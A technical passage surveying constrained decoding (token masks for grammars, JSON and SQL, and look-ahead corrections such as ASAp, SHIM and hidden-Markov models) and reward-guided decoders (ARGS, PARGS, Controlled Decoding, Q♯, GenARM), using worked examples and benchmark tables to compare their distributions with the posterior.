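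Ignoring the future also introduces no error when rewards add up over tokens and the tokens are independent. In another of their examples, the base model writes random bits and each 1 multiplies the potential by e. Applying this factor one token at a time gives each bit a probability of e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.73 of being 1, exactly as under the posterior. Independence is needed as well as additivity because a token with a low immediate reward could otherwise make high-reward tokens more likely later, and a score based only on its immediate reward would undervalue it.

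Zhao and colleagues separate these two effects for potentials applied during generation. Their optimal twist is the current step's potential times the expected product of later potentials. A myopic decoder ignores that expected product, which introduces no error exactly when the product is the same for every candidate token.

A score must also distinguish between candidate tokens while the decoder is choosing among them. Rohatgi and colleagues alter the random-bits example by supplying the correct V* one token late. The delayed score is within a factor of two of the true value at every prefix, but all candidate tokens receive the same score. The decoder therefore returns the base model's distribution, with an error of 0.12 nats per token. So even a V̂ that is close to V* at every prefix can be useless for choosing a token, and small errors in a learned V̂ can accumulate over a long text.

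The myopic rule is also nearly exact when the posterior stays close to the base model. Masking removes only tokens that cannot lead to a valid text, so it never lowers a valid text's probability, and neither does conditioning on validity. The two resulting distributions therefore overlap by at least Z, the base model's probability of producing a valid text, and the total variation distance between them is at most 1 − Z. If the base model satisfies a constraint 95% of the time, that distance is at most 0.05, however long the text.

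A similar guarantee holds for weak rewards. If all texts have the same fixed length and their rewards differ by at most R, a decoder that ignores the reward until the last token has a divergence from the posterior of at most (R/β)²/8 nats. This bound is about 0.001 nats when R/β = 0.1, which is negligible, but 12.5 nats when R/β = 10, which guarantees very little.

In two experiments, correcting the local rule made little practical difference. *PoEM* reweighted its decoder's samples by the product of local normalizing constants, using 64 responses to each of 16 prompts. The correction barely changed the combined reward, and in all six settings it moved the distribution further from the method's target, significantly in five. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) samples an answer by multiplying the next-token probabilities a model gives after several chains of reasoning. Restoring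 the omitted normalizers, while generating several answers in parallel, mostly changed the surface form of the output and left task performance much the same.

These results support using the per-token rule in those two settings, but they are weaker evidence that the distributions were close. The average reward can stay the same even when the probabilities of individual texts change a lot. Reweighting a fixed batch of samples also cannot recover texts that the decoder never produced. In *PoEM*, the sequence-level product only approximated the target, so sampling from it more accurately would not necessarily have helped.

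### When the error becomes large

Ignoring the future causes errors when tokens that look equally acceptable now lead to very different prospects. This often happens because a constraint takes effect late. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) gives the example of a rule that no word may exceed five letters. A language model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule. The mask then forbids the obvious ending, "age", and leaves only improbable continuations. The surviving share L_t suddenly becomes very small, which signals the dead end, but the decoder has already written the words that led there.

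In a real example of this kind, Rohatgi and colleagues asked a small language model for a one-sentence story without the letter e and enforced the rule with a mask. One output contained the word "hamburgars". The base model obeyed the rule in only 6 of 10,000 attempts.

Masking can be especially inaccurate when valid continuations are rare, because one option's chance of success can then be many times another's. If 0.01% of A's continuations were valid and 0.99% of B's, the posterior would give A a probability of 0.01, while masking would still give it 0.50. Only the ratio of the two rates matters here, so 1% and 9% would give the same posterior as 10% and 90%.

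Rhyme, meter and fixed endings are further cases where a constraint takes effect late. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) discusses requests such as a line of exactly twelve syllables or a final word that rhymes with "time". Filling a gap in a text is similar, because the missing passage has to lead into fixed words. Exact sampling in these cases requires V*, the probability that the finished text will meet the condition given each candidate token.

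Computing that probability can be very hard even when the condition is simple. Pachet and Roy prove this with a model whose first m tokens are random bits. These bits assign true or false to the variables of a logical formula. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the model stops immediately; otherwise it writes one more token before stopping. The probability that the text has the shorter length is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^m. Each next-token probability is easy to compute, but conditioning on the length amounts to counting the formula's solutions, and no efficient method for doing that is known. The proof covers only exact calculation in the worst case, so it doesn't show how well a program can approximate V* for ordinary models and requests.

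Fixing the opening words of a text is easy by comparison, since the model continues from them. Pachet and Roy also call a constraint tractable if it depends only on a bounded number of opening tokens. A decoder may still need to look ahead within that opening. For example, masking gets the A/B constraint wrong even though that constraint depends on only two tokens.

Early choices cause larger errors when they commit the rest of the text to one course, such as a proof strategy or the structure of a database query. Later tokens can be locally perfect without correcting for having chosen that course too often. Longer texts have larger errors if they contain more of these choices, but length alone adds no error, as the rule forbidding c shows. If 45% of A's continuations and 55% of B's were valid, one choice would introduce an error of only 0.005 nats. A hundred independent choices like this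 would introduce 0.50 nats, almost as much as a single choice between 10% and 90%. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) notes that a mask for a real grammar checks only that the text so far is grammatical. For such grammars, the size of the distortion has to be measured.

### The same fault as label bias

Researchers encountered this error long before large language models, in programs that label each item in a sequence, such as tagging each word with its part of speech. In 2001, Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira named it label bias in *Conditional Random Fields*. It affects models that move from one state to the next and normalize the probabilities of the possible next states at every step. All the probability that reaches a state must then pass to its successors, a property the paper calls "conservation of score mass", after earlier work by Léon Bottou. An observation can change how the probability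 is divided among the successors, but not the total they receive.

Their example is a model that has to distinguish "rib" from "rob". The letter r leads to two branches with roughly equal probability, one for each word, and each branch then has only one way forward. If the next letter is i, the "rob" branch fits badly, but its only successor still receives all of its probability. The two words therefore stay about equally likely whatever the middle letter is, and the model always picks the one that was slightly more common in training. In the A/B example, normalizing at the second step likewise discards strong evidence against A.

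The bias tends to favor branches with few options. *A Globally Normalized Neural Model for Semantic Parsing* (2021) explains that individual actions usually have higher probabilities when there are fewer to choose from. A locally normalized model therefore favors actions that leave fewer choices later. Dang and colleagues show the same bias in a token mask. Their base model writes three random bits, and a valid text contains exactly one 1, so the posterior gives 001, 010 and 100 a probability of 1/3 each. Masking gives 100 a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each, because the first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but only one valid text begins with 1 and two begin with 0.

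Lafferty and colleagues proposed conditional random fields, which normalize once over the whole sequence of labels instead of at each step. This lets a transition amplify or dampen the score it receives. The global sum can be computed efficiently because each label interacts directly only with its neighbors. A language model's next-token probabilities can depend on the entire prefix, so this shortcut is not available for V*.

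Global normalization can also make a model strictly more expressive. *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks* (Andor, Alberti and colleagues, 2016) proves this for models that see the input only up to the current position, and credits the original theorem to Smith and Johnson. In the paper's example, the input "a b c" should receive the labels A B C, while "a b e" should receive A D E. At the letter b, a locally normalized model has not yet seen the letter that distinguishes the inputs, so its probabilities for B and D sum to at most one, and so do the probabilities of the two correct labelings. A globally normalized model with the same information can bring both labelings' probabilities close to one, because the third letter can still lower the total score of the wrong path.

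Without features that looked ahead in the sentence, a locally normalized parser in one of their tests lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy, while a globally normalized one was almost as accurate as their best model. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) cites a similar benefit of global normalization in streaming speech recognition, where a system transcribes speech before the speaker has finished.

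Local normalization is only part of the cause. Andor and colleagues note that a locally normalized model can represent any distribution over labels if it has access to the entire input at every step, and *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization* (2019) makes the same point about models with sufficiently powerful encoders. A decoder steering a language model lacks information about the rest of the text, which does not exist yet. V* summarizes what the decoder needs to know about that text, so a decoder that uses V* can normalize at every step without bias.

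Looking a fixed number of tokens ahead only partly corrects this error. Andor and colleagues show that repeating the ambiguous letter b enough times makes any fixed look-ahead insufficient. Similarly, if we add k neutral tokens to the A/B example between the first choice and the token that determines validity, a decoder that checks only the next k tokens still gives A a probability of 0.50.

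## How badly do token masks distort outputs under hard constraints?

Locally constrained decoding, the token masking used for JSON, SQL and function calls, produces outputs that nearly always parse. The distance between their distribution and the posterior ranges from near zero to near the maximum, depending on the format and how readily the base model follows it.

### From a grammar to a mask

Developers usually describe a format with a finite automaton or a context-free grammar. An automaton is a diagram of states joined by arrows, which are labeled with the tokens that cause each move. The decoder tracks the current state and permits only tokens after which it can still reach an accepting state, where a valid text can end. A context-free grammar is a set of rewriting rules that can also describe unlimited nesting, such as brackets within brackets. With a grammar, the decoder runs an incremental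 parser, which checks whether the text so far plus each candidate token could begin a valid text.

Tokens often cover only part of a word in the grammar. *The Parser Already Knows* gives the example of a formula that begins with "(bv", where the operator could still be bvand, bvlshr or bvor. The mask depends on both the parser, which advances only once an operator is complete, and the lexer, which keeps track of the unfinished one.

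A token mask can cause a large error even in a short format. Suppose a JSON field may contain only "approved" or "needs review", and the base model would write "approved" with probability 0.30, "needs review" with 0.10 and "needs more information" with 0.60. Conditioning on the allowed values gives "approved" a probability of 0.75 and "needs review" 0.25. The mask allows both "approved" and "needs" as the first word, and the base model gives "needs" a probability of 0.70. After "needs", the mask allows only "review", so the field contains "needs review" 70% of the time instead of 25%.

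Masking can also fail to produce a valid text, because an ordinary mask permits any token that could still lead to a valid text, even one too long for the token limit. Dang and colleagues point out that a model writing JSON could open one brace after another, each legal, and reach its limit with the braces unclosed. In their function-calling tests, only 95.4% of JSON outputs met the format under plain masking, even when the decoder generated 16 texts in parallel and favored the more promising ones.

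### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park, Wang and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the distortion in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024). They asked Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for a binary string ending in 1, and about 90% of its outputs did. When they used a token mask to enforce a grammar that allows 00000 and every five-digit string starting with 1, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1.

The model starts with 0 about as often as with 1, and the mask permits both. After a 0, the only valid text left is 00000. The model doesn't follow the prompt, so it would almost never write this without the mask.

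Park and colleagues' remedy, called ASAp, estimates V* from the decoder's earlier samples. It begins as plain masking, with V̂ = 1 for every permitted prefix. After each sample, it works back from the last token to the first and replaces V̂ at each prefix with

Σ π_ref(v | prefix) × V̂(prefix + v)

V* satisfies this recursion. Masked tokens contribute 0 to the sum, and permitted branches that the decoder has not yet visited still count as 1. The update adds little computation because the decoder already has the base probabilities from sampling.

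In the paper's example, each further 0 has probability 0.45, and the model ends the text after 00000 with probability 10⁻⁸. A single visit to 00000 lowers V̂ for an opening 0 from 1 to 0.45⁴ × 10⁻⁸, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the decoder almost never starts with 0 again. V̂ never falls below V*, and Park and colleagues prove that it converges to V* as samples accumulate, provided the base model always stops eventually.

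ASAp can converge very slowly. In tests on 36 problems, Mistral-7B wrote string-manipulation programs, bit-vector formulas and sentence parses, with 2,000 samples per method on each problem. On some problems the KL divergence had barely improved by the end. Each method's samples were also used to estimate an expectation, which was compared with its value under the target. ASAp reduced the total squared error from 2.26 to 1.24 on the string programs and from 1.85 to 0.80 on the bit-vector formulas. The error rose from 0.11 to 0.16 on the parses, but only six of the problems were parses.

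The effect on correctness was just as uneven. On one string problem where ASAp converged quickly, 1,588 of its 2,000 samples were correct, compared with 12 for masking. On another where ASAp converged slowly, it produced 69 correct samples and masking produced 363, because masking's bias happened to favor the most likely outcome.

ASAp is slow because it corrects V̂ only for prefixes it has visited. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp must encounter each error before excluding it. This works well when there are a few common errors, but ASAp performs much like rejection sampling when there are a great many rare ones.

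### How large the distortion gets

If a format has few enough valid texts to list, researchers can compute the posterior exactly and measure how far masking departs from it. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*. On JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid texts, the total variation distance between the masked distribution and the posterior ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

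Another test used strings of balanced brackets, at most 16 characters long and three levels deep. The distance between the masked distribution and the posterior was 0.996, out of a maximum of 1. Without a mask, Qwen3-8B had about a one in ten million chance of writing a valid string. A toy language model under the same grammar had a distance of 0.42, so the grammar alone doesn't determine the error. The distortion was still easy to notice in the toy model, whose strings averaged 5.9 characters under masking and 2.8 under the posterior.

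The bracket result is mainly evidence that the masking method itself puts no limit on the error, but few applications impose a format that the model would follow only once in ten million attempts. The JSON results are more worrying in practice, because real schemas often contain short lists of permitted values.

Speculative decoding, which many systems use to serve models faster, doesn't change this distortion. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them in a way that preserves its own distribution. When the system applies the mask to both models, it preserves the masked distribution instead. In 33 combinations of model and grammar, Nie and colleagues found that the outputs stayed within a total variation distance of 0.007 of what masking predicts.

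### Why nobody can compute V* in general

Correcting the mask exactly requires V*. Pachet and Roy's result on text length shows that computing V* can be intractable even when the base model is simple, but their proof covers only exact computation.

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, consider texts that consist of a logical formula followed by values for its variables that make it true. Their distribution is a base model that writes 0, 1 or the end marker with probability 1/3 each, conditioned on the text having this form. A finished text is quick to check, but the next-token probabilities after the formula are hard to compute. Lin and colleagues show how to modify any formula so that the next symbol can be 1 only if the original formula has a solution. A fast program for these probabilities would therefore solve the satisfiability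 problem, for which no fast algorithm is known.

Approximation doesn't avoid the problem in the worst case. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, one can prove that no efficient program can estimate all the nonzero next-token probabilities of such a distribution to within any constant factor. A larger network doesn't help either, unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text.

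Grammars are easier in one respect, because a parser can efficiently tell whether a prefix has any valid completion, but finding the probability of a valid completion is harder. Nie and colleagues prove that for general context-free grammars it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, even if the base model chooses every token independently. The proof relies on ambiguous grammars, in which one text can have several derivations. If the grammar were unambiguous and the base model chose tokens independently, a program could efficiently add up the probabilities of the derivations. It could not do this efficiently for a real language model, whose probabilities can depend on the whole prefix.

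A sampler may also lack information. Rohatgi and colleagues give a lower bound for samplers that can score only finished texts. If a base model writes 100 random bits and only one string is valid, such a sampler has to guess and will need about 10³⁰ guesses. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that the worst-case computation can still grow exponentially with length when the sampler can query an approximate reward model on unfinished texts.

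Despite these worst cases, approximations can still be useful on ordinary formats. The most direct is to have the base model complete each candidate token several times and count the valid results. With eight completions per candidate, Nie and colleagues reduced the toy model's distance on the bracket grammar from 0.42 to 0.02, but this took about 86 model calls for every token written. The method needs more completions when valid ones are rare. Estimating a 1% chance of a valid completion with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 completions.

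Looking one token ahead takes almost no extra compute by comparison. The decoder adds up the probability of the tokens that the mask would permit next, reusing the current step's probabilities to avoid another model call. This lowered the distance on the brackets only to 0.36 and slightly raised it on all three small JSON formats in the same comparison, in one case from 0.58 to 0.62.

### Replacing the language model with a simpler one

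Dang and colleagues correct the two failures of masking separately. They first store the automaton as three matrices of zeros and ones, which record where each arrow starts, where it ends and which tokens it carries. This lets a graphics processor check the whole vocabulary at once.

To account for the token budget, a backward pass marks the accepting states at the last position, then moves back one position at a time, marking every state with an arrow to a state marked for the next position. At position t, the decoder permits a token only if it leads to a state marked for t. Suppose the text so far is {"x":7 and two tokens remain. Another digit would leave one token for both the closing brace and the end marker, so the mask permits only the brace. With this method, every output in the paper's function-calling tests met its format, and decoding took 1.10 times as long as unconstrained generation,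 compared with 1.08 times for plain masking.

This mask still gives equal scores to likely and unlikely completions. To estimate their probabilities, Dang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model on about two million samples from the language model. In a hidden Markov model, each token and the next hidden state depend only on the current hidden state, so the backward pass can compute probabilities instead of zeros and ones. For each combination of hidden state and automaton arrow, it calculates the total probability of the continuations that end in an accepting state.

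For a deterministic automaton, where each text follows a single path, this gives the exact look-ahead value of the hidden Markov model. The remaining error comes from using that model to approximate the language model. To hedge against this error, the decoder in practice takes a weighted geometric average of the language model's next-token probabilities and those of the constrained hidden Markov model, with a weight the developer tunes.

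The function-calling tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, and the SQL tests used 500 questions from the Spider benchmark. The decoder generated one or more texts in parallel, using sequential Monte Carlo to reweight them and copy or drop them along the way.

| Task | Texts in parallel | Accuracy, plain mask | Accuracy, hidden-Markov look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls in JSON | 1 | 66.4% | 66.5% |
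| Function calls in JSON | 4 | 69.3% | 70.5% |
| Function calls in JSON | 16 | 69.7% | 71.6% |
| SQL queries | 1 | 59.8% | 56.2% |
| SQL queries | 4 | 65.4% | 67.9% |
| SQL queries | 8 | 67.2% | 69.1% |

When the decoder grew a single text, look-ahead made no difference to function calls and lowered the accuracy of SQL queries. It helped only when the decoder grew several texts, and a gap of about two points on 500 questions could easily be chance. Some of the gain on function calls comes from finishing within the budget rather than from better probabilities. Look-ahead slowed generation by a factor of 3.1 to 10.2, depending on the number of hidden states.

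Automata also become large. The SQL grammar required 31,858 states at the token level even as a nondeterministic automaton, which can accept the same text by several paths, and building a deterministic version ran out of memory. The backward pass over a nondeterministic automaton counts a text once for each path that accepts it, so the look-ahead value is no longer exact even for the hidden Markov model.

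### Predicting the correction from the parser's state

*The Parser Already Knows* presents SHIM, an approximation that needs less compute. The parser and lexer states already summarize the part of a prefix that matters to the grammar, so SHIM predicts V* from those states and the candidate token. To train it, the researchers draw 1,000 texts from the unmasked language model for each grammar, replay each text through the parser, and label every token by whether the finished text was valid. A small classifier, fitted to these labels in at most five minutes, estimates the chance of a valid finish. The decoder multiplies each permitted token's probability by that estimate.

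Unlike ASAp, SHIM applies what it has learned from one prefix to any other with the same parser and lexer states. The drawback is that it treats those prefixes alike even when the language model would continue them very differently. The main test used Mistral-7B-Instruct as the base model and 14 of the bit-vector grammars from the benchmark Park and colleagues used.

| Method | Mean KL divergence (nats) | Seconds per text |
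|---|---|---|
| Plain mask | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, candidate token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

The logistic regression matched or beat plain masking on 12 of the 14 grammars. It also ran faster, probably because it avoided dead ends that force the decoder into long completions. The comparison puts ASAp at a disadvantage, because it had 100 samples per grammar here and 2,000 in its own paper. But more samples were impractical, and on the full SQL grammar ASAp needed about 84 minutes for a single text. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly revises a text. In a pilot, this method took 2.4 to 20 times as long as SHIM per valid text.

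The divergences in the table probably understate the distortion, because the researchers computed them only over valid texts that appeared among 1,000 unmasked samples. They rescaled each method's probabilities to sum to one over that set. A text like 00000 in Park and colleagues' example would almost never appear in the set, so the divergence would leave out half of the masked model's outputs. SHIM also needs valid texts for training. If the base model produced valid text 6 times in 10,000, as in the earlier story without the letter e, 1,000 training samples would probably contain at most one valid text.

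The evidence for SQL is thin because it comes from only four queries. SHIM matched or improved on masking for most of them, but masking was the most accurate on the only query that joined two tables.

### Required steps that the model rarely writes

A look-ahead model trained on the base model's own texts works poorly when the constraint requires something the base model rarely does. Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *Meta-Ctrl* when using Llama 3 8B to plan household tasks for a simulated robot. One automaton enforces the format of each action. Another tracks the state of the room, such as whether the dishwasher is open, and whether the plan has reached its goal. A single token-level automaton for both would have needed 107 terabytes of memory, so the second treats each action as one symbol, which brings the total below 2 gigabytes.

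On 342 tasks in the VirtualHome simulator, the unconstrained model reached the goal 21.3% of the time. Masking for format alone reduced this to 1.4%, although 97.3% of the plans ran without error. Because the decoder always took the most likely token, it produced short, well-formed plans that rarely reached the goal. Masking with both automata raised success to 81.7%.

Adding a trained hidden-Markov look-ahead raised it further, to 90.4%, but an untrained one that treats all actions as equally likely reached 90.7%. Yidou-Weng and colleagues attribute this to actions such as SLEEP and PLUGIN, which some tasks require but which never occurred in about 100 million tokens sampled from the language model. A model that closely imitates those samples gives such actions almost no probability, so it penalizes plans that include them.

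An exact V* would handle a rare action that every valid plan must contain. Every prefix without the action would have a lower value because the action is rare, and the value would jump once the plan included it. A model fitted to samples without the action has no data for estimating that jump. If a plan can satisfy the automaton without the rare action, even the exact posterior would tend to avoid that action, and if the resulting plan is wrong, the error comes from the target. The two look-ahead models differ by only 0.3 points here, and the experiment measured task success rather than distance from the posterior, so it mainly shows that training a more faithful model does not necessarily help.

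### The case for plain masking

Plain masking adds about 8% to decoding time, needs no training data and works with any grammar the parser supports. It never allows a token that breaks the format, and the budget-aware version removes the remaining failures with little extra computation when the format fits in an automaton. The corrections above all require more samples, more computation or a model fitted in advance, and some made particular cases worse.

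Masking is also accurate when the base model already follows the format, because the total variation distance between the masked distribution and the posterior is at most the base model's chance of writing an invalid text. On one of the bit-vector grammars in SHIM's tests, the measured divergence was only 0.006 nats. Developers can estimate how often the base model writes invalid texts by sampling without the mask and parsing the results, and describing the format in the prompt often lowers this failure rate. When the rate is high, the bound no longer guarantees accuracy, although the mask may still be exact, as with the rule forbidding c.

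The formats on which masking is guaranteed to be accurate are also the ones on which rejection sampling needs few attempts. If 95% of unmasked texts are valid, drawing until one parses takes 1.05 attempts on average and samples exactly from the posterior. A mask is still convenient in that case, because the program can show each token as it arrives and never has to start again. When only one text in a thousand is valid, rejection sampling takes a thousand attempts on average, and masking is not guaranteed to produce valid texts in close to the right proportions.

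## What do reward-guided decoders use as a score for an unfinished text?

Reward-guided decoders usually score an unfinished text with a neural network. A parser can check whether an unfinished text could still become a valid one, but no such check exists for a reward like helpfulness. Published decoders differ in what their scores estimate, and many do not estimate the look-ahead value V*.

For example, suppose the base model begins a text with A or B, each with probability 0.5, and then writes one of two endings. After A, both endings earn a reward of 1. After B, one ending earns 5 and has probability 0.1, and the other earns 0. The table shows how much the odds between A and B depend on the kind of score used, assuming β = 1 and a network that has learned the score perfectly.

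| Score for an unfinished text | Steered odds for the first token |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on finished texts | Not determined |
| Reward model trained on prefixes | A, by 1.9 to 1 |
| Average reward of the base model's completions | A, by 1.65 to 1 |
| Average potential of those completions (V*) | B, by 5.8 to 1 |
| Token scores that add up to the reward | B, by 27 to 1 |

The posterior's odds are 5.8 to 1 in favor of B.

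### Reward models trained only on finished texts

ARGS scores prefixes with an ordinary reward model, trained only on comparisons of complete responses. The usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). In Khanov and colleagues' main experiment, the trained model scored the preferred response higher in 74.58% of validation pairs.

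This loss is computed only on finished responses. Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model can therefore minimize it and still assign any value to a prefix. In their extreme case, every prefix scores 0 and only the finished text receives its reward. All candidate tokens then have equal scores until the last step, so the decoder draws every token but the last from the base model. It would choose between A and B at even odds, but prefix scores that led to any other odds would fit the training data equally well.

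The theorem describes what the loss permits, but a real network's training on finished texts does carry over somewhat to prefixes, since ARGS raised the average reward. Perhaps the network rates a prefix roughly as if the response stopped there, which would make the score myopic. Khanov and colleagues found that the average reward rose and then fell as they increased the weight on the reward, and they suspect that a high weight favors short-term rewards. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) found that ARGS often produced gibberish as its responses grew longer.

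### Reward models trained on prefixes

Rashid and colleagues' remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on prefixes as well. They cut both responses in a pair to the same length and let each prefix inherit its response's label, so the beginning of the preferred response counts as the better beginning. This requires no new human judgments, which would be hard to collect because people struggle to compare half-finished responses. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the scores satisfy

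σ(r(prefix₁) − r(prefix₂)) = probability that a response beginning with prefix₁ is preferred to one beginning with prefix₂

This score does take later text into account, but that text comes from the responses in the preference data, which may differ from the base model's own completions. The score also measures how often a prefix leads to the better response, and depends very little on how much better that response is. If the data match the base model in the example, a text beginning with B beats one beginning with A with probability 0.1 × σ(4) + 0.9 × σ(−1) = 0.34, so the decoder favors A by 0.66 to 0.34. Raising the best ending's reward from 5 to 50 would barely change those odds, although the posterior would then put almost all its probability on B.

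Rashid and colleagues also relate PARGS to RLHF. For each length i, let π_i be the KL-regularized optimum over prefixes of that length, proportional to π_ref(prefix) × exp(r(prefix)/β). PARGS draws its next token v with probability proportional to

π_i(prefix + v) / π_(i−1)(prefix)

The posterior's next-token probability is also a ratio of two prefix probabilities, but both come from a single distribution over finished texts. In PARGS they come from two different RLHF policies, and summing π_i over the last token does not generally give π_(i−1), so the error factors L_t do not cancel.

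Rashid and colleagues accept this to avoid summing over all completions. They also argue that no prefix length gives a better RLHF policy than another. That argument is less convincing when the goal is a distribution over finished texts, because the reward of the finished text then determines a single policy.

They tested PARGS on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-2 Large as the base model, and on dialogue, with Llama 2 7B. They compared it with the average-reward method that Mudgal, Lee and colleagues introduced in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), and with best-of-10, which draws ten complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. They also compared it with PPO and DPO, which train the language model itself. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and DPO trains directly on preference pairs. A separate full-text reward model scored 100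 outputs per method.

| Method | Mean reward, summaries | Mean reward, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, top-k sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 |
| PPO | 2.41 | — |

Training on prefixes clearly helped with summaries. On dialogue, the gap between ARGS and PARGS was only half a standard error, and best-of-10 did far better than both. GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred PARGS to best-of-10 on 55% of summaries but only 36% of dialogues. In the dialogue setting, where the reward model was about 20 times smaller than the language model, PARGS added about half the base model's computation, while best-of-10 added nine times the base model's computation.

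As the "excellent" review showed, a higher mean reward does not imply a smaller distance to the posterior.

### Average reward and average potential

Controlled Decoding scores a prefix by the average reward of the texts that the base model would write from it. Mudgal and colleagues call this average V*, and their decoder multiplies each base probability by exp(V*/β). The posterior requires the average potential instead.

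Mudgal and colleagues prove that this rule uniquely maximizes, for a single token, the expected gain in future reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model at that token. The gain is calculated as if the base model writes everything after the current token, but the decoder continues to steer, so it can reach good endings that the base model would rarely write. They acknowledge that their formulation is more restrictive than one for whole texts.

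In the example, the average rewards are 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so Controlled Decoding favors A by e^0.5, or 1.65 to 1. But a decoder that went on steering after B would write the ending worth 5 about 94% of the time. Its average reward would be 4.71, at a KL cost of 1.96 nats. The difference is B's soft value:

ln(0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9 × e⁰) = 2.76

A's soft value is 1, so B is e^1.76, or 5.8, times as likely as A under the posterior. Controlled Decoding's distribution over finished texts is 0.59 nats from the posterior, and the total variation distance between them is 0.48.

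Both scores average the potentials φ over the base model's completions. The factor exp(average reward/β) is the geometric mean, and V* is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is smaller unless every completion has the same reward, in which case the two are equal. When β is large, the soft value is approximately the average reward plus the variance of the reward divided by 2β. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) treats expected reward as a linear approximation to the soft value for weak rewards. In the example, the average-reward rule favors A at every β, while the posterior favors A when β is above about 3.3 and B when it is below.

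Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Q♯* that this mistake can persist however small β becomes. In their example, the left branch always gives a reward of 0.1, while the right branch gives 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. As β approaches zero, the average-reward rule always goes left and earns 0.1, whereas the posterior always goes right and earns 1.

They also conclude that the average-reward rule is further from the base model when the base model rarely goes left, but their calculation counts only the choice of branch. Following the rewarding path within the right branch adds another ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats to the posterior's distance from the base model, so the conclusion holds only if the base model goes left less than a twentieth as often as it goes right.

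### The difference with right-or-wrong rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0, and let p be the chance that the base model completes a prefix correctly. The two scores are then

V* = 1 + p × (e^(1/β) − 1)

average-reward factor = e^(p/β)

V* and the average-reward factor both increase with p, so they rank prefixes in the same order, but they produce very different probabilities. At β = 0.1, raising p from 0.5 to 1 doubles V* and multiplies the average-reward factor by 148. Raising p from 1% to 10% increases V* about tenfold and the average-reward factor by a factor of only about 2.5. The average-reward factor therefore changes too little when success is unlikely and far too much when it is likely.

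Zhou and colleagues' method, Q♯, estimates V*. They compared it with Controlled Decoding on grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). Both methods used a learned value function to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Q♯'s value function was a 1-billion-parameter network, used at β = 0.1.

| Base model and test | Accuracy, base model | Accuracy, Controlled Decoding | Accuracy, Q♯ | KL from base, Controlled Decoding | KL from base, Q♯ |
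|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.80 | 8.69 |

Q♯ moved less than half as far from the base model in every case, and its accuracy was at most 2.2 percentage points higher. That advantage may not come from estimating V*, because Q♯ also used a different loss and collected more data during training. In Zhou and colleagues' ablation, replacing the loss with squared error lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH, and a second round of data collection added about a point on each.

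A theorem in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) helps explain the large divergences. It shows that if the reward is bounded by B and a text has at most T tokens, ARGS and Controlled Decoding diverge from the base model by at most T × B/β nats. For rewards between 0 and B, the posterior diverges by at most B/β nats, whatever the text's length, because exact look-ahead values apply the reward only once over the whole text. With a right-or-wrong reward and β = 0.1, the posterior's limit is 10 nats, which Controlled Decoding exceeded on MATH with both models.

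Q♯ stayed within the limit but was still far from the posterior. At β = 0.1, exact sampling from the posterior would solve any problem 99.6% of the time if the base model solves it 1% of the time. The most common of eight answers from unsteered Llama 3.1 was correct on 57.0% of the MATH problems, so the model must solve many of those problems fairly often. One sample from Q♯ was correct on only 46.7%, probably because the small network often fails to distinguish partial solutions that will succeed from those that won't.

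The two scores agree at p = 0 and p = 1, so the choice between them matters less when each option leads to certain success or certain failure. Zhou and colleagues ran tests on a path-finding task roughly like this, in which several paths leave a central node and only one reaches the goal. The base model had learned to pick a path at random, and both Q♯ and Controlled Decoding corrected this almost perfectly.

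### Token scores that add up to the reward

GenARM divides the reward of a finished text among its tokens. Xu and colleagues write the reward as a sum of log probabilities from a second language model, π_r, and train it on the same pairs of complete responses as an ordinary reward model. The decoder then samples from

q(v | prefix) ∝ π_ref(v | prefix) × π_r(v | prefix)^(1/β)

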